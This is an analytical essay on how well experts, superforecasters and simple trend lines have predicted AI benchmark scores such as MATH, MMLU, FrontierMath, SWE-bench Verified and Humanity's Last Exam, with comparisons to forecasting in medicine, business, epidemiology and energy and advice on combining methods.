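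A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the 33% came from a set of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the survey was open, each of the top four models had solved one problem, though not all the same one, and together they had solved three. The median forecast of 14% amounted to solving about two problems, and one lucky guess or easy problem would have moved the score by almost seven points. The benchmark also gets new problems over time, and the institute's question was about the best score. The best of several scores on small sets is more likely to be high by luck than a single score on one large set. Even so, a jump from one solved problem to five is hard to explain by luck alone, and experts had expected it to take five years.

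The median forecast leaves out both the disagreement among forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by 2030. Across the LEAP questions that asked for ranges, differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

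LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate look too low as well, but their deadline has not passed. In April and May 2026, when the longest horizon was 1.5 hours, experts predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

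METR's 50% horizon has doubled every 196.5 days on average since 2019, the slowest rate METR found. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours would have grown to about 3.7 hours by the end of December, so the median forecasts implied slightly slower growth than the average. Growth at the same rate from 3.1 hours in early May would reach about 7 hours by the end of December, and it would have to slow sharply for the median forecasts to be right.

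Superforecasters predicted faster progress than experts or the public on some LEAP questions. They expected AI systems to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Another question was when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median forecasts were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute considered parity likely. Parity falls slightly short of beating the superforecasters' score, but even their 2028 forecast now looks late.

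Superforecasters knew ForecastBench better than most people did, and they used that knowledge in their forecasts. Several pointed out that many questions rewarded quick access to data, and that testing new AI systems every two weeks created a good chance that one would win by luck. They could therefore forecast an early date for an AI win without believing that AI systems would soon be better forecasters in general. Although superforecasters are generalists, they had the kind of knowledge about a test that experts are supposed to contribute to a panel.

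### Todd's review of his own forecasts

Todd, a writer on AI and one of LEAP's panelists, reviewed his own predictions in October 2026. He had expected more progress than most of the panel but still underestimated it. He found that three of his formal forecasts were within the ranges he had given or on course to be. His two misses, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low.

His FrontierMath forecasts were 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The record reached 94% more than three years before the later date, so he was nearly right about how high scores would go but wrong about when. A forecaster can make the same mistake on any benchmark that is about to enter the steep part of an S-curve. A client who asks for a forecast for only one date can't tell whether a low number reflects this timing mistake or a belief that the problems are too hard.

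Todd blames most of his low forecasts on choosing values midway between two trends and on dismissing small early gains. He also says he gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would accelerate further. He says he had corrected the two main errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. His example is a forecast of 6 hours for METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026, which looks better than the panel's medians, but the outcome is not yet known.

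Todd also misjudged what benchmark scores meant. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem as important as the Millennium Problems by the end of 2027. He had expected FrontierMath to stay difficult for AI for longer, and thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new mathematical ideas. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the Millennium Problems. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated it, so the forecast may not count as a miss, but Todd already considers his estimate far too low.

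Todd also thinks that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, that AI experts did better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events the leaders expected within six months happened within six to eighteen months. This ranking is weaker evidence than his account of his own errors, because the groups mostly answered different questions and company leaders rarely give probabilities that can be scored. It also doesn't fit LEAP's forecasts for the 80% horizon and ForecastBench, where superforecasters predicted progress at least as fast as experts did.

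### Who was too slow, and on which tests

People in every group underestimated benchmark progress at some point. Superforecasters clearly predicted slower progress than experts in 2022, but the difference was small or reversed on some questions in 2026. Superforecasters have also been changing their minds faster. Between LEAP's first survey and its spring 2026 survey, they raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, while experts raised theirs by 0.20.

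A forecaster can follow a trend and still be cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one panelist predicts that self-driving cars will have a 2.2% share of ride-hailing in 2027, while the median expert predicts 7.3%. He bases his forecast on the assumption that the share will double every year, which brings it to 17.3% in 2030, close to the experts' 20%. He and the experts disagree mainly about the next year or two, the period that most benchmark questions cover.

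Forecasters most underestimated progress on tests of language models' reasoning in mathematics, exam subjects, programming and hacking. Most of the large underestimates were on tests where the record started below 50%, which left room for the score to jump. Forecasters' predictions were too high for adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures resistance to deliberate attacks, and for SWE-bench Verified, where the record was already high and the test had faults.

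Comparing the predicted rise with the actual rise helps show whether forecasters' errors have shrunk. Each forecast in this table covered a period of about a year or slightly less.

| Benchmark and deadline | Predicted rise | Actual rise | Share predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 5.8 points | 43.4 points | 13% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 8.2 points | 18.6 points | 44% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 27 points | 47 points | 57% |
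| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 35.5 points | 48.1 points | 74% |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 94% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 16 points | 16.7 points | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 16.3 points | 9.2 points | 177% |

The figures for 2025 are much better, but different people produced them. LEAP's experts answered the LiveCodeBench Pro question in late 2025, when they had seen four more years of progress than Hypermind's 2021 contest forecasters. They predicted that the record would rise about 7 points from 6.7%, and it rose at least 27 points. Their predicted rise was at most about a quarter of the actual rise, so they did little better than the Hypermind forecasters.

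FrontierMath gives a more direct comparison. By January 2025, AI Digest's respondents had predicted a median score of 40% for the end of that year. In August, Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and was more optimistic than most LEAP forecasters. The typical LEAP forecast was therefore lower than the AI Digest median, even though it was made seven months later and for a deadline a year further away. Different starting scores may account for part of the gap. The rest of the gap suggests that the AI Digest survey did well mainly because of who chose to answer it, so a client who recruits a conventional expert panel shouldn't expect the same accuracy. Recruiting only optimists is also risky, because one year of fast progress can make all of them look skilled.

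Organisers tend to ask about new benchmarks on which systems still do badly and many developers are competing. Scores are most likely to jump on these benchmarks, so forecasters' record on MATH and FrontierMath is less useful for judging forecasts about obscure or nearly saturated ones.

The number of benchmarks also exaggerates the amount of evidence. The exercises above supply about 15 results, excluding the Metaculus tournament and METR's unfinished series. If the errors on any two of them had a correlation of 0.5, all 15 would provide only about as much evidence as two independent results. The causes of the surprises suggest a similar number, since large language models that write out their reasoning were behind those of 2022 and reasoning models were behind most of those since late 2024.

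A simple correction for past errors would not have worked well in 2025. Raising every AI Digest median by 10 points, about the size of the 2022 miss on MMLU, would have made the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld more accurate but those for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified less accurate. The average error over the four benchmarks would have fallen only from 10.1 points to 9.8.

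## People and trend lines on the same questions

A forecast that misses by ten points can still be the best one available at the time. Checking this requires applying a trend line to the same question, using only the data the forecasters had when they answered. The largest exercise to include this check is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

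### The tournament's two simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (September 2025) reports results for the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The institute compared participants with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule.

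Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain given that educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the Forecasting Research Institute reported only weak evidence that these pooled forecasts beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat the trend. The pooled forecasts and the trend may have been about equally accurate.

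Simple rules of this kind usually take the form

no change: forecast = x

trend: forecast = x + hd

where x is the latest value, d is the average past change per period and h is the number of periods until the deadline. For MMLU in June 2023, the no-change rule gives 67.5% and the trend rule gives 85.5%. Versions of the trend rule differ in how far back the average goes, and in whether it measures change in points or as a percentage.

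The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slowly changing quantities, whose trends continued.

A rule that always predicts no change has an advantage on questions about unlikely events. Suppose ten independent questions each ask about an event with a 2% chance. There is an 82% chance that none of the events will happen, in which case forecasting 0% every time gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while correctly forecasting 2% gets 0.0004. The 2% forecast has a better expected score, but the difference is so small (0.0196 against 0.0200) that detecting it reliably would take nearly 800 independent questions. A forecaster who says 5% each time has an expected score of 0.0205, which is worse than the rule's.

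This depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, the forecasting rule would receive an infinite penalty if even one event it had put at 0% happened.

With slow-moving quantities, subject knowledge has little left to add. Suppose that a quantity changes by μ a year on average, with independent random deviations whose typical size is σ. If the trend rule averages n past yearly changes, the expected squared errors after h years are

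no change: h²μ² + hσ²

trend: hσ² + h²σ²/n

The trend rule is therefore better whenever the size of μ is greater than σ/√n. If a quantity rises by 3 units a year, give or take 1, and an analyst uses five past changes to forecast two years ahead, the no-change rule typically misses by 6.2 units and the trend rule by 1.7. Someone who knew the true average pace would still miss by 1.4, because the deviations from it are random. An expert who can't foresee those deviations can improve on the trend rule by at most 0.3 units.

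Benchmark scores often behave differently. Minerva's 43-point jump on MATH was far larger than any earlier change, so forecasters could have used their knowledge to improve much more on the trend line, though they mostly failed to do so.

The institute's published comparison combines all 38 questions and doesn't include a separate score for the rules on AI. The rules probably did much better on some subjects than on others. On carbon capture, a forecast of zero would have missed the 2024 result by 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters' median missed by 0.31 million and the experts' by 0.59 million. On AI, the no-change rule would have been badly wrong in predicting that the MATH record would stay at 50.3% and that no AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

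The participants also did badly on these AI questions, but they at least gave the outcomes some probability. A straight line through the two MATH records available in July 2022 would have passed 100% before the end of 2023, so the trend rule would have needed a ceiling to be usable. The result for all 38 questions is good evidence that a panel can fail to improve on a trend, but weak evidence about benchmarks, because they were only a small part of the tournament.

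### MATH and MMLU in June 2023

The Berkeley questions allow a comparison on benchmarks alone. The table shows July 2022 forecasts of the records on 30 June 2023, with errors (in points) in brackets. The straight lines are fitted to earlier records, using Steinhardt's monthly pace for MATH and least squares for MMLU. For MMLU, the Metaculus forecast was close to Steinhardt's.

| Forecast | MATH (result 69.6%) | MMLU (result 86.4%) |
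|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% (−19.3) | 67.5% (−18.9) |
| Straight line | 85.1% (+15.5) | 82% (−4.4) |
| Steinhardt | 73% (+3.4) | 82% (−4.4) |
| Metaculus | 74% (+4.4) | – |
| Hypermind | 64.1% (−5.5) | 72.5% (−13.9) |

The no-change rule, which was hard to beat in the tournament, did worst on both benchmarks. People beat the straight line on MATH by at least ten points. On MMLU, the line tied with Steinhardt and was much better than Hypermind. Averaged over the two benchmarks, Steinhardt missed by 3.9 points, Hypermind by 9.7 and the line by about 10.0, so Hypermind's average error was much closer to the line's than to Steinhardt's.

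Hypermind's forecasters still had four weeks to revise these forecasts. Steinhardt thought at the time that their MMLU median was too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would already have raised the record to about 74%. A straight line fitted without this information still came within five points.

Two questions can't settle which method is better. If two methods are equally good, each has a one in four chance of winning both times. Steinhardt didn't win both, since he tied with the trend line on MMLU. Both records also relied on GPT-4, so the two results aren't fully independent.

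The ranking also depends on choices that have little to do with forecasting skill. For MMLU, a simpler line drawn from the first score to the last gives 85.5%, which is only 0.9 points off and would have beaten everyone. For MATH, the contest's rules on training data excluded a method that would have raised the record to roughly 80%. Had the rules allowed it, the straight line would have ranked first of four forecasts instead of last. It would have been about 5 points too high, while Metaculus, Steinhardt and Hypermind would have been about 6, 7 and 16 points too low.

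### The same benchmarks over other periods

For June 2022, the Hypermind forecasters missed by 37.6 points on MATH and 10.4 on MMLU. The flat trend line missed by 43.4 points on MATH, so the forecasters did slightly better there, but neither MATH forecast was accurate enough to be very useful.

On MMLU, an analyst in August 2021 had two eligible records, from July and October 2020. A line through those two points reaches 90% by June 2022, which is over 22 points too high. By the end of August 2021, however, the record hadn't moved for ten months, so a line from the July 2020 score to the record at that date is much flatter. It reaches only 53%, almost 15 points too low. The forecasters were more accurate than either line. With so few data points, the person fitting the line has to judge the pace of progress, which is at least as hard as forecasting the score.

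Over three years, the S-curve was more accurate than Metaculus on MATH. In July 2022, Metaculus users gave a median forecast of 88% for June 2025. An S-curve through the same two MATH records, with a ceiling of 100%, gives more than 99%. The record had already reached 94.8% by January 2025 and couldn't fall, so Metaculus was at least 6.8 points too low and the S-curve was at most five points too high. The same S-curve was about 18 points too high for June 2023.

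The curve succeeded with only the assumption that progress would not stall, because any steep S-curve will be near its ceiling after three years. The crowd seems to have expected a long slowdown after the first year, which was reasonable given how other benchmarks had developed but did not happen on this one.

### SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks in 2025

In February 2025, shortly after the AI Digest survey closed, Pimpale and colleagues published statistical forecasts for January 2026 on three of its benchmarks. They extrapolated Chatbot Arena ratings and converted them to benchmark scores. The table compares their forecasts with the survey medians and with the starting scores that the survey showed after OpenAI announced o3. Errors are again in brackets.

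| Benchmark | Result at end of 2025 | Survey median | Statistical forecast | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 88% (+7.1) | 87% (+6.1) | 71.7% (−9.2) |
| Cybench | 82% | 62% (−20) | 66% (−16) | 35% (−47) |
| RE-Bench | 1.13 | 1.1 (−0.03) | 0.73 (−0.40) | 0.61 (−0.52) |

On SWE-bench Verified, the two methods gave almost the same forecast, and both were too high. One passage in the paper puts the statistical forecast for early 2026 at 85% instead of 87%, which would make it more accurate than the human forecast by three points instead of one. Either difference is too small to mean much on a single question.

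The similarity between the two forecasts is more interesting than the lead, because they were based on different evidence. Survey respondents had seen o3 and argued that reasoning models would be especially good at coding. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves almost entirely to older kinds of model, and warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for reasoning models. They also set the ceiling at 100%. If OpenAI's later audit is right about how many problems were faulty, neither method allowed for enough of them.

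Pimpale and colleagues also estimated when the record would reach 90%. Their central estimate was March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. The record was still 80.9% in February 2026, so their central estimate looks early. Their range leaves about another year and a half for the record to reach 90%, but if the benchmark has a ceiling near 84%, their score forecast would be wrong even if they had extrapolated AI ability perfectly.

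On Cybench, the statistical forecast was four points closer than the survey forecast but still much too low. Where they could, Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts for each benchmark, one for a model with a few basic tools and one that included the best public systems. These were 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% on Cybench. The researchers thought the gap was smaller on Cybench because developers had put far less effort into getting high scores on it. A curve fitted to a period of little effort will be too low if companies start trying harder. Survey respondents also forecast too low, in their case because many expected companies to hide high scores.

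RE-Bench is the only benchmark on which people clearly beat the statistical forecast, but it is also the least fair comparison, because the only statistical forecast was for a basic set-up. METR had supplied the scores of eight models and reported making little effort to get the most out of them. The survey asked for the best score under much looser rules, which allowed a system to make many attempts and keep the best one. Pimpale and colleagues also took the highest achievable average to be 1.67, while the maximum scores in the survey's notes average 1.82. Raising their forecast in proportion brings it only to 0.80, so the difference in maximums explains little of the gap.

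The no-change rule is a very low standard for a benchmark forecast. People beat it on all three benchmarks and on the survey's other two. They missed the OSWorld record by 12.6 points and the FrontierMath record by 0.7, while the no-change rule missed by 48.1 and 16.7.

### Trend lines inside people's heads

Many survey respondents extrapolated from past data, so the survey doesn't cleanly compare judgment with extrapolation. On RE-Bench, Epoch AI found that people who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 tended to rely more on past rates of improvement than those who forecast higher or lower. The actual result, 1.13, fell within that range. But respondents often didn't explain which data they had used, and their extrapolations led to different forecasts.

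The same habit produced poor forecasts of revenue. Many respondents expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to double or triple in a year. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly out of date. Epoch AI later calculated a starting figure of $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, almost five times the corrected starting value. An analyst using a published formula would have made the same mistake, and a better starting value would have removed less than half of the error.

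The Forecasting Research Institute's trend line for ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on forecasting, projected that AI systems would match superforecasters in November 2026. People's median dates for AI to beat the superforecasters' score ranged from 2028 to 2033. By July 2026, four months before the trend line's date, the institute thought several systems had probably matched the superforecasters. Beating a score takes longer than matching it, but probably not long enough to make the experts' or the public's forecast correct.

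On this question, the analyst had a regular series of scores on a scale with plenty of room left, and the gap had been narrowing steadily. For MATH in 2022, there were two scores and a recent jump. Extrapolation unsurprisingly did well in the first case and badly in the second, but someone choosing a method in advance would have had to recognise which kind of case it was.

### Evidence from medicine

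Researchers in other fields have compared people with formulas far more often. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty such studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The studies covered outcomes such as success in training, return to crime and recovery from mental illness. In each one, researchers compared clinicians' judgments with predictions from a statistical rule. The rule was at least as accurate in all but one study.

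*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from psychology and medicine that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while clinicians were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In many studies, there was little difference. More experienced clinicians didn't do better against the formulas, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from interviews.

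The finding about interviews is relevant to benchmark forecasters, who also have vivid information of uncertain value, such as rumours about an unreleased model. Like clinicians, they have to combine different kinds of evidence without fixed weights, and may weight the same fact differently from day to day.

But the designers of the formulas in these studies could often learn from hundreds of earlier patients who resembled the next one and whose outcomes were known. On MATH, an analyst in 2022 had only two records to learn from, and the system that set the next record differed from both of its predecessors. The medical results therefore favour using a formula for routine cases more than they favour extending a trend line from a handful of records.

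Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula may have no variable for broken legs because they are so rare, but anyone can see that the prediction needs to change. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified gave forecasters a similar reason to overrule a trend line.

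People can be too quick to find reasons to overrule the formula. Expecting companies to hide high Cybench scores seemed like a good reason to forecast below the trend, but respondents who did so became less accurate. A fact justifies overruling the formula if its effect is both nearly certain and large. The audit identified specific problems on which a correct answer could be marked wrong, whereas the argument about Cybench relied on a guess about what companies would choose to publish.

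### Evidence from business

Companies usually start with a statistical forecast and let managers adjust it, much as Steinhardt started with the MATH trend and slowed it. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, studied more than 60,000 product sales forecasts that software had produced at four companies. Managers had adjusted many of them, and the researchers compared the forecasts before and after adjustment with actual sales.

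The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecasts worse. Managers may make a large change because they know something specific, such as the date of a promotion, and a small one because they feel they ought to contribute. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that the managers were too optimistic.

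Steinhardt's adjustments fit this pattern only in part. For MATH, he cut the trend's forecast from 85% to 71%, a large downward change that reduced the error from 15.5 points to 1.4. He later moved up two points towards the Metaculus crowd, a small change that raised the error to 3.4. But for MMLU, he slowed the trend from the official record, which lowered the forecast from about 82% to 78% and increased the error by almost four points. He reversed that increase only by allowing for the better scores that existing models could already reach.

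Sales managers can also learn more easily when to adjust, because they see results every week or month for many products, while someone who adjusts a benchmark trend may wait a year for one result. The usual bias differs in direction too. People who forecast benchmarks have mostly underestimated progress, so advice to distrust upward adjustments could make their forecasts worse.

Statistical skill doesn't guarantee beating simple rules in business forecasting either. The practitioners' journal Foresight reports that "surprisingly few participants" beat the no-change rule in the 2024 VN1 forecasting competition. Sales of an established product can stay around the same level for years, whereas a benchmark record can only hold or rise, and it usually rises quickly while developers are competing on it.

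### Evidence from epidemiology

People do better in some comparisons where conditions change quickly. For *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) asked researchers and volunteers to predict weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. They compared the pooled answers with epidemiological models and with a combined forecast from models submitted by other research teams. Everyone made their forecasts in real time during the winter of 2020–21, so nobody could adjust a model after seeing the outcome.

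The researchers used a score that, like the CRPS, rewards distributions for being both narrow and close to the result. Lower scores are better. For cases two weeks ahead, the crowd's score was about 11% lower than that of the combined models, but for deaths it was 26% higher. People were also overconfident.

A plausible reason for the difference is that deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so a model can estimate much of next week's death toll from infections that have already happened. New cases depend more on what people and governments do next, which someone who follows the news may anticipate.

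The nearest equivalent for benchmarks is a system that exists but hasn't yet taken the test. If developers have published its scores on similar tests, an analyst can use the statistical links between benchmarks to predict its score on this one. Next year's record is more like next month's cases, because it depends on decisions that developers have yet to make. This comparison gives only tentative support to human forecasters, because four weeks is very short for a benchmark forecast. People who can anticipate a government's response this month may have no advantage in predicting a new training method next year.

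### Evidence from energy technology

Forecasts of energy costs resemble benchmark forecasts more closely, because they concern technical progress over several years. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' forecasts of 2019 costs with those of simple statistical models. They covered six technologies that had both real cost data and expert forecasts, and made the models' forecasts as if from various earlier years.

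The models followed either of two well-known laws:

Moore's law: cost = a × e^(−bt)

Wright's law: cost = a × Q^(−b)

where t is time and Q is the total amount installed so far. Moore's law, in this general form, makes the cost fall by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time the installed total doubles. If b is 0.32, for example, each doubling makes the technology about 20% cheaper. The choice resembles the one between forecasting benchmark scores from dates and from training compute. Wright's law also has the same practical difficulty, since the analyst has to forecast how much people will install.

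The models' medians were closer to the real costs than the experts' were, and their ranges contained those costs more often. But nearly every technology improved faster than any of the methods had predicted. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policies and social and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. People who extended older AI trends had a similar problem when the pace changed with the arrival of reasoning models.

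The experts were also overconfident in at least some respects. They generally gave narrower ranges than the models for costs in 2030. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past technology forecasts often find the same weakness, with real values falling outside experts' ranges too frequently.

This is the best evidence from outside AI for preferring a trend line to a panel of domain experts. It applies most directly to measures with a long history and no ceiling, such as METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index. It applies less well to one new benchmark, where a single advance can take the record from near the bottom of the scale to the middle. Benchmarks can also have errors in their answer keys, a problem with no equivalent in energy costs.

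New energy technologies, like new benchmarks, have too little history to fit a curve. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues developed in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much each installation had to be customised, then projected its costs from how quickly costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, between 83% and 100% of the projected ranges overlapped with real costs. Those costs were already known, so the test is less convincing than a forecast made in advance. But experts can apparently judge such features reliably even for new technologies, whose future costs they have predicted poorly.

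## Choosing a method, or combining them

A client who needs a benchmark forecast can use human judgment for some parts of it and trends in past data for others, as the geothermal method does. But combining the two takes extra effort, and for some questions one alone is clearly better.

### Matching the method to the question

| Situation | Favoured method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One to three comparable records | Judgment, starting from similar benchmarks | A single jump sets the slope of the line, as on MATH in 2022 |
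| Six or more comparable records and a steady pace | Trend | The analyst can test the curve on scores left out of the fit |
| Record below about 10% | Judgment, with a wide range | Low scores hardly show when the steep part of the S-curve will begin |
| Record within about 15 points of the ceiling | Trend, with a ceiling taken from an audit | An error in the ceiling matters more than an error in the pace |
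| Deadline within three months | Judgment, starting from the current record | One release can decide the result, and people can find out which models are due |
| Deadline one to three years away, no maximum score | Trend, fitted over several periods | Single releases matter less, and experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow |
| A known event with a clear effect, such as a corrected test | Trend, adjusted by a person | Past scores can't reflect the event |
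| Budget under about $100 a question | Trend, plus an AI system's forecast | Neither costs much, and the money wouldn't pay a person to do research |
| Readers who will challenge the forecast | Both, published separately | Readers can rerun the curve and dispute the forecaster's reasons |

The cut-offs are untested rules of thumb. Many questions will match several rows that list different methods. An analyst should then usually choose based on the number of comparable records, because without enough of them it isn't possible to estimate the pace or check the curve. Borrowing data from other benchmarks only partly solves this. Ho and colleagues found that their joint scale explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

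Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, illustrates the first row. When its creators released it in January 2025, the best model they tested scored 8.3%, and there were no earlier scores from which to draw a trend line. They wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the highest score on 12 February 2026 was 48.4%. A forecast of no change would have been 40 points too low. The creators' forecast was far more useful, although nobody can score it properly because they didn't give a probability.

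### Showing forecasters the trend first

The easiest way to combine the methods is to send forecasters the fitted curve along with the question. This helps people who would otherwise dismiss a rise from 2% to 4% or wouldn't have time to collect past scores.

IARPA, which ran the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, later held a Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test combinations of people and machines. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of one entry, SAGE, which 1,085 people used over eight months to forecast 398 questions. The combined system was more accurate than a comparison group without machine forecasts. Skilled forecasters who saw machine forecasts also did better than those who saw only the historical data. This supports giving a panel the extended curve as well as the past scores, though the questions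 were about geopolitics and closed much sooner than most benchmark questions do.

The main risk is anchoring. If everyone on a panel starts from 87%, their forecasts will probably cluster around 87%, and the client may mistake this for independent agreement. Their errors will also be more alike, so pooling the forecasts will cancel out less of the error. An organiser can reduce the problem by collecting a private forecast from each person before showing them the curve, then letting them revise. Comparing the two sets of forecasts shows how much the curve changed them. Showing curves for two or three fitting periods also helps, because no single number then looks official.

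### Adjusting only for a stated cause

A stricter approach is to make the trend the default forecast and require a written cause for every change to it. For each cause, the forecaster gives a probability and an effect in points. For example, a 60% chance of an event that would lower the score by 5 points lowers the expected score by 3 points. The forecaster should also keep the two outcomes separate in the distribution, because the event will either lower the score by 5 points or not happen.

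This rule discourages the small, vague changes that often made sales forecasts worse in the study by Fildes and colleagues. A client could refuse any adjustment of less than two points.

Forecasters who adjust a trend line can easily count the same evidence twice. For example, someone might raise a forecast because companies are spending more on computing power every year. If spending also grew throughout the fitted period, the line's slope already includes its effect. An adjustment makes sense only if the forecaster expects spending to grow faster or more slowly than before. A reviewer can check for double counting by asking whether each proposed cause was already at work while the earlier scores were rising.

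A panel may also list several reasons to forecast below the trend and none to forecast above it, because obstacles to progress are easier to think of than methods nobody has invented yet. The organiser can ask forecasters for at least one cause in each direction, and accept an effect of zero if they can defend it.

### Averaging separate forecasts

The client can also have one person fit a curve and others make a forecast without seeing it, then average the two. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed two decades of research on this practice and concluded that it can substantially improve accuracy. He also concluded that simple methods such as an equal average often work reasonably well compared with more complicated ones.

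If the two methods have typical errors s₁ and s₂, and the correlation between their errors is r, the typical error of the average is

½ × √(s₁² + s₂² + 2r·s₁·s₂)

If both methods are typically off by 10 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of the two forecasts is typically off by 8.7 points. If one method is typically off by 10 points and the other by 15, the average is off by 10.9, which is worse than using the more accurate method alone. At the same correlation, an equal-weight average beats the better method only if the worse method's typical error is less than 1.3 times the better one's. If the errors are independent, the limit is 1.7 times.

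The forecasts for June 2023 show that averaging can either reduce error or increase it. The straight line was too high on MATH and too low on MMLU, while Hypermind was too low on both. Averaging them gives 74.6% for MATH and 77.3% for MMLU, which lowers the mean error over the two benchmarks to 7.1 points, from about 10 for either method alone. But averaging the line with Steinhardt's forecasts would have raised his mean error from 3.9 points to 6.9. He had already used the trend and, for good reasons, predicted slower progress than it implied, so averaging would have partly reversed his adjustment.

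Averaging also does little when both methods miss in the same direction, as they did on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench in 2025.

### An illustration with Humanity's Last Exam

The following example forecasts the record on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam in September 2027. The scores are real, but the probabilities are assumptions chosen to show the method, so the result is not an actual forecast.

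*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the benchmark's paper, reports a best text-only score of 13.4% in early 2025. By September 2026 the best score was 61.4%. The forecaster's first job is to look for newer scores. On 25 August, the record on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* was 55.5%, and a line ending there would have given a forecast three or four points lower. By November, a model had scored 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions that the benchmark's creators released on 22 September. That score can't extend the line because HLE-Diamond is a different selection of questions.

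The two scores used here may not be fully comparable either. The paper's abstract describes 3,000 questions, whereas Artificial Analysis uses 2,158 text-only questions from a May 2025 revision.

With a ceiling of 100%, the logits of the two scores are

ln(0.134/0.866) = −1.866

ln(0.614/0.386) = 0.464

The logit rose by 2.330 in about 19 months, or 1.472 a year. Another year at that pace gives 0.464 + 1.472 = 1.936, which converts back to 87%.

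Two scores are too few to estimate how much the pace varies, so the example assumes that next year's pace follows a bell curve on the logit scale, with a standard deviation of half the past pace. A spread this wide seems reasonable because METR's doubling times differed by more than a factor of two depending on the fitting period.

A forecaster would then consider several facts that the line leaves out:

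- Faulty questions. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partly confirmed this. These subjects make up about 18% of the test, so their faults alone would lower the ceiling to about 95%. If a tenth of the other answers are also wrong, it falls to about 86%.
- Leaked questions. The test is public, so new models may have trained on its answers, including the wrong ones. That could push scores up, even past the ceiling. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* describes a private set of questions that its creators use to check for this.
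- Tools. Web search or the ability to run code could raise scores. The example assumes that the question forbids both, so the forecaster ignores any score achieved with them and makes no adjustment.
- Falling interest. Artificial Analysis now classes the original test as a legacy evaluation, and HLE-Diamond makes up 10% of its main index. A developer who wants a high ranking therefore gains nothing from the original. There is also some interest in a different kind of test. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue for measuring how reliably models do easy tasks.
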